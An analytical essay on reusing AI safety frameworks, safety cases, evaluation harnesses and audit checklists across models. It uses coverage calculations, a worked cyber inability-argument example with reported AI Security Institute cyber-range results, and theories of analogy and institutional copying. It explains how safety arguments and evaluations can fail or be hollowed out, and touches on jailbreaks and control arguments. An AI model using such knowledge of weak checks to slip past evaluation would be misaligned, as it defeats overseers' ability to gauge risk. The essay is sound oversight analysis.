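# Reused AI safety frameworks: when the same structure does not cover the same risks

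## Safety templates and what they are meant to cover

Companies that build advanced AI models publish policies on how they will keep those models from causing serious harm, and they run standard tests before a release. Regulators and auditors then read the policies and the test results. Few of these documents are written from scratch. A company drafting its first policy can look at a dozen others, and an evaluator can run last year's test software on this year's model, which saves a lot of work. But a safety document's headings are easier to reuse than the analysis originally written under them.

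Safety policies can cover the same risk under the same heading but define it with very different precision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, puts excerpts from company policies side by side. Under "Capability Thresholds", the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 sets its biological threshold at the point where an AI's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats, necessitating strict, proactive measures." Its threshold for hacking is the same sentence with "cybersecurity threats" substituted. Both sentences are generic enough to fit any company's policy. Under the same heading, Meta refers to threat scenarios that it has written out. In one, small cells of people with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. In another, a well-resourced expert group can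 procure a high-impact biological agent and scale up its production. Meta sets its threshold by how far a model would uniquely enable such a scenario, so a tester knows which attacker to imagine and which step to test.

The comparison is a little unfair to G42, which gives more detail later in its framework, including a concern about software for designing biological molecules. And Meta's scenarios describe attackers rather than any particular Meta model. Still, a reviewer who checked only for a threshold section would pass both excerpts.

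A *template* is a reusable structure for a safety document or test, with places to fill in for each new system. *Coverage* is the share of a system's expected harm that a set of checks would catch or prevent. If hazard i has probability pᵢ and would do harm hᵢ, and the checks have a chance cᵢ of stopping it, then

coverage = Σ pᵢhᵢcᵢ / Σ pᵢhᵢ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a model's expected harm comes from hazard A and 20% from hazard B, and that a safety template's checks stop 90% of the harm from A and none from B. The checks then cover 72% of the expected harm. Reusing the same template for a model with these proportions reversed lowers coverage to 18%. This is an example of *shell-only transfer*, in which a template's form carries over to a new system but its coverage does not.

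Nobody can calculate this fraction exactly for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), because the denominator includes hazards no one has thought of. A reviewer can probe parts of it with a *planted-fault test*, which runs a check on a system known to contain a fault to see whether the check finds it.

### Four kinds of template

A *safety case* lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the paper's sketch of an example, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests and reports from outsiders the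 developer has invited to attack the system. The scope covers who can use the model and includes a buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software. Once the model outgrows that buffer, the developer must write a new case.

A developer could reuse the objective and the outline of the argument almost unchanged from one model to the next, but not the scope or the evidence. It would also have to defend again its choice of which capabilities signal danger. A reviewer's job is to look for *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt a step, which the argument must answer. Copying an earlier safety case fits poorly with the reason the format was introduced. Buhl and colleagues recount that "assurance" in industries such as energy and transport once meant following fixed design rules. After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push developers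 to assess their own systems comprehensively, and safety cases emerged as the alternative.

An *evaluation harness* is the software, tasks, prompts and scoring rules that evaluators use to run a set of tests on a model. It is probably the easiest of the four templates to reuse, and the most misleading when reuse goes wrong, because the new score still looks comparable with last year's. Many of the tasks are *proxy tasks*, which stand in for a dangerous activity that cannot be tested directly, such as making a pathogen. A proxy that tracked the real activity for one model may not track it for another. *Elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability during a test, also has to suit the model, since prompts that worked best on an old system can fail to bring out everything a new one can do.

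The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) ("the Code of Practice") provides a good list of what evaluators must supply anew for each model. Signatories commit to reporting on each model separately. They describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, compare scores with human baselines where these apply, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

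However, there is an argument for leaving a harness unchanged. METR (2024) pointed out that developers may face intense pressure to build new evaluations that produce the result they want. Keeping a test fixed prevents its owner from quietly making it easier, though the test may become outdated.

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. It usually centers on *risk tiers*, which are defined levels of capability or risk at which stated safeguards become necessary. The company also describes when it will test, how it will protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, when it would halt, and who oversees these commitments. A framework applies to the whole company, while a safety case applies to one system. Buhl and colleagues argue that a developer cannot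 make a safety case just by showing that it followed its framework, and that it must also explain why following the framework keeps risk acceptable.

The Code of Practice divides the work in the same way. A signatory keeps one Framework, which it reassesses at least yearly once a model is on the market, and writes a Model Report before each release. The report must justify accepting that model's risks. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, which is hard to do with borrowed text.

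An *audit checklist* is a list of items that an auditor confirms one by one, such as that a control exists, that someone is responsible for it, and that a record shows it in use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, would convert easily into one. It lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, security of weights and incident response. But the developer's duty is to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and a company with badly chosen thresholds can do that as well as any other. For each new system, the auditor still has to decide which models and deployments are in scope, which records to sample, and what would count as failing.

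### How frontier frameworks came to look alike

The similarities among these frameworks trace back to the first company policy, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published on September 19, 2023. The policy's levels loosely followed laboratory biosafety levels, so it was itself adapted from another field's template. Anthropic warned that AI, unlike biosafety, would almost certainly need rapid iteration. It credited ARC Evals (now METR) with originating the approach and hoped the policy would inspire other companies.

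A week later came METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the general version, with sample language for each part. METR proposed five components:

- **Limits:** which observations about dangerous capabilities would make further scaling unsafe.
- **Protections:** which safeguards are necessary to contain the risk.
- **Evaluation:** how the developer will catch early warning signs.
- **Response:** whether it will pause if protections lag behind.
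- **Accountability:** how outsiders can verify that it keeps its word.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that the writer Holden Karnofsky formalized the idea as "if-then commitments", which state that if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place. This is a template, so the protection it provides depends entirely on which capabilities and mitigations are filled in for X and Y.

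In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks that would include the point at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". Four more companies joined later. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, then published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which it described as a preliminary consensus among member firms on structure. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. Over half of the frameworks then in existence had appeared that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

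Regulation followed frameworks that companies had already written for themselves. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, though adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. California's governor approved SB 53 that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish a framework if they have over $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the bill, the California Legislature reasoned that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

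Policymakers agree more on calling for safety frameworks than on what the frameworks should cover. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. All nine call for a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation, but they differ on which harms count. The American bills set high thresholds. California's SB 53, for example, covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm. A company could therefore write two frameworks with identical headings, one for California and one for the EU, and be right to list different hazards under them. CSIS also found disagreement on outside checks.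 Illinois requires third-party evaluation, while California and New York ask only for disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits five leading developers with fuller frameworks but finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth".

### The case for templates

People had good reasons to promote shared forms, and one of the main ones was to make policies easier to compare. METR hoped in 2023 that third parties would improve companies' policies by comparing and criticizing them. It still maintains an index, *Published company policies*, for that purpose, and notes that listing a policy is not an endorsement. The shared form helped METR report that all twelve policies provide for accountability but only seven commit to full elicitation, a gap that would be much harder to spot among twelve documents with nothing in common.

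Regulators stress the effort that reuse saves. The European Commission tells companies that signing the Code will mean less administrative burden and more legal certainty than proving compliance by other methods. The Code also recognizes the efficiency of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and it does not ask signatories to duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. A company can rely on an earlier assessment when a new model meets the Code's test for being similarly safe or safer. This is reasonable up to a point, since evaluators who don't have to rebuild their software every time have more hours for the parts that need thought.

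A template also helps people remember what to cover. Buhl and colleagues expect that writing out an explicit argument will expose assumptions that a framework leaves implicit, such as the assumption that a model below every threshold is safe enough. METR made a similar point about policies, arguing that a developer adopting one has to decide which capabilities it could not handle safely, and so which tests matter most.

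METR also described voluntary policies as practice for later rules, a way to work out the details of testing and train people whom regulators could hire. It added that regulators need not copy the policies exactly. The International AI Safety Report's update says that variety among frameworks makes standardization harder but may also reveal which approaches work best. If everyone adopts the same form early, there will be less opportunity to compare approaches.

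Most of these benefits are expected rather than demonstrated. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that have long used them, and that critics accuse the format of giving a false sense of assurance. The benefits also differ in how much they depend on coverage. Two documents can be easy to compare and quick to produce even when both are nearly empty. But a template reduces omissions only if its prompts fit the system, and a list drawn up for a chatbot may not cover what an autonomous agent can do.

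### Three failures that look alike on paper

If the cyber section of a new model's safety report repeats the previous model's section almost word for word, a reviewer can't tell from the text alone how that happened.

The team may have compared the two models, honestly judged the old analysis adequate, and reused the section without noticing that the new model can call outside tools. Under the Code, changes such as new tools, further training and more computing power at the time of use can require an updated report.

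Someone may also have pasted the section in without comparing anything, because the form had a space for it. Ready-made text makes this easy, even when the supplier is careful. METR, for example, warned that the mitigations in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) may not be sufficient for their risk tiers.

Or the company invented the content, and the report describes tests that never ran.

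SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibits large developers from making them about compliance with their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. On a plain reading, a fabricated statement fails the good-faith condition, while a statement from a team that made a sensible comparison and missed something should meet both conditions. Thoughtless copying is harder to classify, because the person who pasted the section may have believed every word, but it is hard to call a claim about a new model reasonable when nobody looked at the model.

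The remedies differ as well. Penalties may deter fabrication, and making a named person responsible for each section may discourage careless pasting. A conscientious team that overlooked a change already believes it has done the work, so it needs a way to find out which differences between two systems would invalidate the old argument.

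## When a reused safety argument still holds

A short safety argument shows where reuse goes wrong: "If a model fails a certain set of hacking tests, it cannot help an amateur attack a power grid. This model fails the tests. Therefore it cannot help an amateur attack a power grid." Logicians call an argument *valid* when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. This argument is valid for every model, but it is *sound* for a given model only if its premises are true for that model.

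Anyone with access to a new model can recheck its test scores. It is harder to check the premise that if a model fails the tests, it can't do the real task, because that might be true of last year's models but not this year's. A reused argument is still valid, but the developer has to establish both premises again, because a valid argument with an outdated premise looks the same on paper as a sound one.

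### A worked example

Rewriting the coverage formula in terms of the harm that gets through makes it easier to see where protection is lost:

C = 1 − [Σ p·L·(1 − d)] / [Σ p·L]

Here p·L is a hazard's expected loss (its probability times its harm), and d is the chance that the checks stop it.

Suppose a company designs checks for a chatbot and then reuses them for a coding agent, which can run programs and edit files. The hazards and numbers in this example are invented.

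| Hazard | Chatbot: expected loss | Chatbot: chance stopped | Coding agent: expected loss | Coding agent: chance stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | 50 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| False advice | 30 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Leaks of private data | 15 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Damaging actions taken with tools | 5 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

For the chatbot, the checks miss 5 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 16 of the 100 units of expected loss, so coverage is 84%. For the coding agent, they miss 1 + 1 + 12 + 60 = 74 units, so coverage falls to 26%, even though the company hasn't changed any headings.

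Most of this fall in coverage comes from damaging actions, which the old checks don't cover. Leaving them unchecked was defensible for the chatbot, where they made up 5% of the expected loss, but they make up 60% for the agent. The leak check also works less well on the agent, but fixing it would raise coverage by only eight percentage points, to 34%. A company that retested all its old checks on the new system would find only the fault in the leak check. It would have to redo its hazard analysis to notice that damaging actions now make up most of the expected loss.

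Coverage is also a share of expected loss, so it doesn't show whether the total has grown. Both systems' losses add up to 100 units here for convenience. If the agent's total expected loss were three times the chatbot's, the loss getting through would be 222 units for the agent, compared with 16 for the chatbot.

### The cyber inability template, link by link

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an *inability argument* for cyberattack risk, which is an argument that a system could not do the harm even with no safeguards in place. The template is detailed enough for readers to examine each step separately. It starts from the objective of no unacceptable cyber risk and runs through risk models, proxy tasks and evaluation settings to test results. Most steps depend on a *side-claim*, an assumption that makes the step legitimate, such as that the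 list of risk models is adequate or that the test tasks represent real attacks. A side-claim that was true for one model can be false for a new one, even if the document hasn't changed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), some of whose staff co-wrote the template, published results in December 2026 that show how fast this can happen. AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack from start to finish. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

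Suppose a developer had written an inability case for GPT-5.6 Sol, claiming that the model could not break into a well-secured network, and then reused the case for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the risk analysis would still apply. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and since an attack must be one or the other, that division holds for any model. Under conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the paper's main example, the model helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer must assess at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This saves a lot of testing as long as the model fails. If it succeeds,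 the developer has to assess the harder risk models too, because the result doesn't show whether the model is capable of those.

The list of attackers also goes out of date. The template mostly covers how much a model helps a human, though it includes agents that a skilled attacker might build. Goemans and colleagues left AI systems that act autonomously for future research and called such capabilities speculative. Two years later, AISI reported that models had compromised a network without human help. A developer still using the 2024 list could measure how much the model helps an amateur but miss what it can do on its own.

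Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer relies on monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. Evidence for the emergency protocol probably transfers better than anything else in the case, because it is mainly about the company rather than the model. If staff had practiced withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, the drill would still be evidence that they could withdraw GPT-6 Astra, as long as the same people ran it on the same kind of servers. The drill would be worthless for a model with openly published weights, since nobody can recall the copies. Executives might also be more reluctant to withdraw a more profitable model.

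The link between risk models and proxy tasks is more fragile. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the test-taker proves success by retrieving a hidden string. Goemans and colleagues require the developer to show that success on these tasks predicts success in real attacks, and that the pass mark separates skill levels that matter in practice. Ideally, the developer would base the pass mark on experiments with people who have only internet search to help them.

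Both justifications weaken as scores approach the ceiling. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's evaluation comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, reports average success rates of 100% for Astra and 94% for Sol on its narrow network-attack tasks, 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% and 51% on evading detection. One model always succeeded on Zero Energy and the other always failed, yet a reader who saw only the network-attack scores would think the two were nearly equal.

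A ceiling score doesn't undermine an honest inability argument, because the developer needs the model to fail and can see that it hasn't. It is much more dangerous in a comparative argument, where the developer concludes that a new model is about as safe as an old one because they score about the same. Irregular avoided this problem by also running harder tests, which separated the models more clearly. But it observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", whereas Zero Energy had many of the defenses that security experts recommend. Whether GPT-6 Astra can beat a hardened target therefore depends a good deal on whose definition of "hardened" is used, so a developer who reuses the term needs to keep the same definition.

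Evaluation settings can become outdated even when the tasks are still good. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving prompts, tools and surrounding software until further effort brings little gain, a standard that rises whenever someone discovers a better method. The model can also change while keeping the same name. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model), which did better and was the first to complete both of the cyber ranges AISI then had.

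Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* shows how quickly a retesting schedule can go out of date. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, under a fixed limit on how much text the model could process. Over a year, the older estimate implies slightly less than a threefold increase and the newer one almost sixfold. AISI calls such measurements inexact predictors, but a developer who had scheduled its next test using the November estimate would probably have tested too late.

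The conditions of the Zero Energy test limit what it shows about real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders and the head start are good reasons not to assume that the models would do as well against a guarded network. Turning off the safeguards makes the result a poor guide to what the public can do with the model, but it was the right way to test an inability argument, because such an argument is about the model without safeguards.

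Test results are the part of a safety argument that goes out of date fastest, because a score applies only to the model tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on a test network don't show that a later model will fail there too. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the same network in a median of 15.4 hours and for $168, according to Constantin. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer." If the estimate that the capability doubles every 4.7 months is roughly right, building this harder test took about as long as one doubling.

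After these results, nobody could honestly complete the inability template for either Astra model with a claim about well-secured networks, so the developer needs a different kind of argument. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" for cyber risk. OpenAI's next tier, "Critical", includes models that can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, and AISI's results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach it. The OpenAI safety overview of GPT-6 Astra accordingly stresses monitoring and resistance to *jailbreaks*, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Goemans and colleagues would call this a *control argument*: the system is capable of harm, but its safeguards prevent it. This argument needs evidence of how often the safeguards fail under attack, so years of evidence about what earlier models could not do are of little use. OpenAI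 sensibly reuses some tests to check that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, but these tests cannot show how it handles new ones.

### Modules, theories and confidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about reuse than the Astra results would suggest. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, they want a structure that practitioners can apply "across model types, lifecycle stages, and regulatory regimes". They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types, combine them into templates, and add four patterns for recurring problems, such as what to do after a model update or how to judge a system when no one knows the right answers. A team would keep the reasoning structure and substitute its own claims and evidence.

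This has considerable merit. Lee and colleagues observe that organizations may mean substantially different things by "robustness claim", so a shared vocabulary would help reviewers. They also propose a registry of verified cases that oversight bodies could use to compare systems. They acknowledge that older arguments are hard to apply to AI, because developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, and a company that builds on someone else's model may find that it has changed without notice.

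New claims and evidence do not fix a reused safety argument if the inference connecting them is wrong. One of Lee and colleagues' patterns covers marginal risk, where a team argues that a new system is no worse than an existing one. Suppose a team used it for GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the baseline and Irregular's network-attack scores as the evidence. The claim would be specific to Astra, and the evidence would be accurate and recent. The team would still reach the wrong conclusion, because small differences in score no longer corresponded to small differences in risk. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a government system for evaluating tenders, but a single example cannot show whether a module still covers the same risks when it is reused for another system.

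*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem more directly by applying an existing method, Assurance 2.0, to the cyber template. In this method, a safety case can justify a difficult inference with a *theory*, a separately documented body of methods and knowledge about one topic. An industry committee might standardize a theory, including what evidence it needs. A theory is therefore also a kind of module, but each safety case that uses one must show that the theory is appropriate for the system and that the team has applied it correctly.

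Their hypothetical example shows why the condition matters. A developer notes that no novel cyberattack has caused more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of its detection, and infers that an AI-enabled attack will not do so either. The historical claim could be true, but the inference needs a theory of why AI-enabled attacks would resemble past ones in speed and scale, and a more capable model makes that resemblance doubtful.

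Lee's and Barrett's proposals are partly compatible, since a team could take its layout and vocabulary from Lee and colleagues and still defend every inference as Barrett and colleagues require. How much work that saves is still in dispute. It can save a lot in some industries. Barrett and colleagues mention ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, which set out how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. They found no equivalent for frontier AI, so each developer has to decide how much assurance work is enough.

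They also calculated how much confidence each part of an argument needs. For a fragment of the cyber case with just seven components, all of which had to be true, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Suppose the argument is reused for a new model, and six components hold as well as before but confidence in the seventh falls to 80%. Confidence in the conclusion then drops to about 77%. A reviewer who checked most of the components and found no problems could easily miss the weak one.

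These figures are better for comparing arguments than for deciding whether a system is safe. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary, and separate lines of argument for the same claim could give better numbers. Of 19 safety practitioners in a survey that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view. The source of the inputs is also unclear. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 simulated experts, all running on the same OpenAI model, how likely various objections to the cyber case were to succeed. The estimates barely changed when they repeated the exercise, so the method is reproducible, but copies of one model can easily share the same mistake.

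Developers also usually want their own systems to pass. Barrett and colleagues warn of motivated reasoning, in which someone tries to show that a system is safe rather than find out whether it is. An inquiry found this attitude behind the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft. Reusing an argument that has already led to approval once adds to the temptation.

### Which similarities matter

People who reuse a safety argument are reasoning by analogy that because it worked for one system, it should work for a similar one. Any two AI models are similar in countless ways, and philosophers have tried to say which similarities matter.

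Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) distinguishes horizontal relations, which are resemblances between two things, such as an echo and a reflection of light, from vertical relations, which connect the properties within one thing, usually as cause and effect. For Hesse, a resemblance supports a prediction only if it is causally connected to the predicted property and the two things are not known to differ in an essential way. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same developer and almost the same score for evading detection, but neither fact explains why Sol failed on Zero Energy. Sol presumably failed because it could not find a route through a network where none had been planted, and Astra differed in that respect.

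On Hesse's account, a reused argument should still hold after changes that don't causally affect the hazard and fail after changes that do. It would be evidence against the account if superficial resemblances, such as having the same developer, predicted safety just as well. In practice, people often don't know the causes. Lee and colleagues note that nobody can interpret the internal mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms, so a reviewer may have to rely only on correlations between test scores and behavior.

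In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner argued that people understand analogies by matching relations rather than surface features, and that they prefer relations that form a connected system. When someone compares an atom to the solar system, they map the idea of small things orbiting a large one and ignore that the sun is yellow. In later experiments by Gentner and colleagues, people judged an analogy's soundness mainly by its structure, but surface features strongly influenced which earlier story they remembered when they read a new one.

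If safety staff behave similarly, they will reuse an old case because the product looks familiar, and will notice a mismatch only when someone makes them compare the two systems closely. Gentner's account would lose support if staff reliably chose precedents with the same underlying hazards without prompting. The account also suggests why templates are so persuasive. A safety case is a connected system of relations, from hazard to test to conclusion, and a copy keeps all of them, so it will seem like an excellent analogy even if one of the relations is false for the new model.

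Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) is the most useful of the three for a reviewer. Bartha requires anyone making an analogy to state the connection that held in the original case, which may be causal, logical or statistical, and to give some reason to think it could hold in the new one. Any factor essential to the original connection is critical, and the analogy fails if a critical factor is known to differ. Other differences matter little. In the imagined case for GPT-5.6 Sol, the critical factors would include how well the tests predict real attacks, how thoroughly evaluators drew out the model's abilities, and whether the model needs a human to direct it. Its price and writing style would not be critical.

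This theory predicts that safety arguments will transfer well between systems that match on every critical factor. Frequent failures between well-matched systems would count against the theory, or at least against anyone's ability to apply it. But any failure can be explained afterwards by declaring that some overlooked factor was critical, so a fair test would require developers to write down the critical factors before running the new model.

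### Why organizations copy the form anyway

Sociologists have an explanation for why a company would reuse a document without asking whether the analogy holds, and it does not assume that anyone is careless. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because outsiders regard them as proper, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. When those structures get in the way of daily work, the organization keeps the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. Staff then avoid close inspection and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

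For AI, this predicts that companies will publish safety frameworks that have little influence on what their engineers do, and that reviews will confirm that procedures exist without testing whether they work. If a framework led a company to make decisions against its own interests, that would count against the prediction. OpenAI's ratings are modest counterevidence. The company publicly said that it could not rule out the "Critical" tier for GPT-6 Astra, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, which would be odd if the framework existed only to reassure people. Stronger evidence would be a record of launches that the company delayed or restricted because of a rating.

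In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organizations in the same field resemble one another. *Coercive* pressure comes from governments and from other organizations they depend on. *Mimetic* pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organizations to imitate those that seem successful. *Normative* pressure comes from professionals who share training and move between employers. All three can make organizations more alike without any evidence that the similarity makes them more effective. Possible examples in AI include the EU's Code of Practice, the companies that followed Anthropic's first policy, and the small circle of evaluators who advise several developers.

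However, resemblance is weak evidence for this theory, because companies would also converge if they had all found the best solution. Their response to new evidence is more informative. If DiMaggio and Powell are right, companies will copy new headings from a prominent rival or a new law, but be slow to copy an improved test that brings no prestige. If companies are learning what works, a result like Zero Energy should lead them to change their cyber tests and thresholds quickly, and companies with different products should list different hazards under the same headings.

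Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) is about plans for disasters that nobody knows how to manage. Clarke calls these plans *fantasy documents*. They serve mainly to convince an audience that experts are in control, though they are not necessarily dishonest. Planners make them believable by claiming that the unfamiliar disaster resembles something familiar. People planning for the aftermath of nuclear war, for instance, drew on experience with natural disasters, as if evacuating a city under nuclear attack were a larger version of evacuating one before a hurricane.

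If Clarke is right, planners will rely most on claimed affinities where they have the least relevant experience, and will choose comparisons that make a danger look manageable. Barrett and colleagues' example, which reasons from past cyberattacks to future AI-enabled ones, has this form, though they invented it as an illustration and raised doubts about it themselves. Planners who test the affinity and publish the result even when it is unwelcome would be evidence against Clarke's account. AISI did something close to this. It had acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and other features of well-defended networks, so success on them was an imperfect guide to real attacks. It then built a more realistic range, which it expected to last, and reported within three weeks of the final test runs that the range had not lasted.

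## Company frameworks that share a structure

Most companies publish their frameworks, so readers can compare their contents as well as their headings. METR compared twelve policies and identified nine common elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven describe how they will secure model weights. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

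METR warns that each policy is unique and that some differ substantially. According to its list of the hazards in each policy, Google DeepMind covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models. Meta covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

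METR counts deployment safeguards as present in all three policies, but a safeguard against insecure code does not stop someone from making a pathogen. Cohere may have good reasons for its choice of hazards, since the hazards depend on what a company's models can do and who uses them. But readers can't tell from a count of shared elements whether a company chose carefully which hazards to cover or just left some out.

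### Scoring the commitments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades the same twelve companies' frameworks instead of only noting which elements are present. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each criterion a weight. They scored every framework on every criterion, for a total of 780 scores. With each score they published their reasoning, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement, so a company can point to the exact passage it disputes.

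The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be blamed on unsolved science, because another company has already written down a better commitment.

Companies could gain more by copying each other on governance than on risk analysis and evaluation. A company that matched the best of its peers would score 75% on governance, where the median is 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, where the median is 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can take governance practices from older industries, while the methods for analyzing frontier AI risks may still be under development. If so, companies can more easily borrow useful material about how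 to govern themselves than about how to assess their models.

The scores also show that a shared heading guarantees little about the content under it. All twelve policies provide for accountability, but the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has listed in advance, which is the kind of gap that made coverage fail in the earlier coding agent example.

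Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. Companies often write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Several measure their own risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, others can follow without breaking their own rules.

The study lists three limits: its scores reflect whether a commitment is present, not how good it is; a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents; and scoring involves judgment. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a framework covers 18% of the expected harm. For example, a company could get credit for promising outside testing but hire poor testers.

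The criteria are also a kind of template. They follow a risk management framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the scoring study. A company that managed risk well in an unfamiliar way could score badly. The findings about missing items are probably more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check whether a document includes a risk tolerance.

The Future of Life Institute found "weak teeth" in 2026, which suggests that fuller frameworks have not necessarily brought firmer commitments. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that some commitments weakened between versions without a clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

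### A framework that anyone can copy

In August 2025 METR released an example framework into the public domain, so a company can copy it without permission or credit. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the Code of Practice. Some passages are ready to use, while others are placeholders with bracketed notes about what the developer has to supply.

The section on hacking is among the more complete, with enough detail for a tester to use. A model reaches the risk tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect its weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants access to its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for misuse, and train the model to refuse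 harmful requests. For harmful manipulation, METR left only a note that the developer should define a measurable tier.

The bracketed notes contain most of the warnings, which a company would lose if it deleted the notes to tidy up the draft. Besides the caution about weak mitigations, METR explains in the notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the descriptions don't always show how to measure them. In a November revision, METR (2025) added that it did not believe the example reduced risks to acceptable levels.

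Even a well-chosen number goes out of date. Models that can break into AISI's Zero Energy range unaided have very probably passed the eight-hour tier. If so, a company that copied the hacking section today would have no higher tier to watch for, although METR tells developers to include at least one tier beyond their models' current abilities.

### xAI's limit on lying

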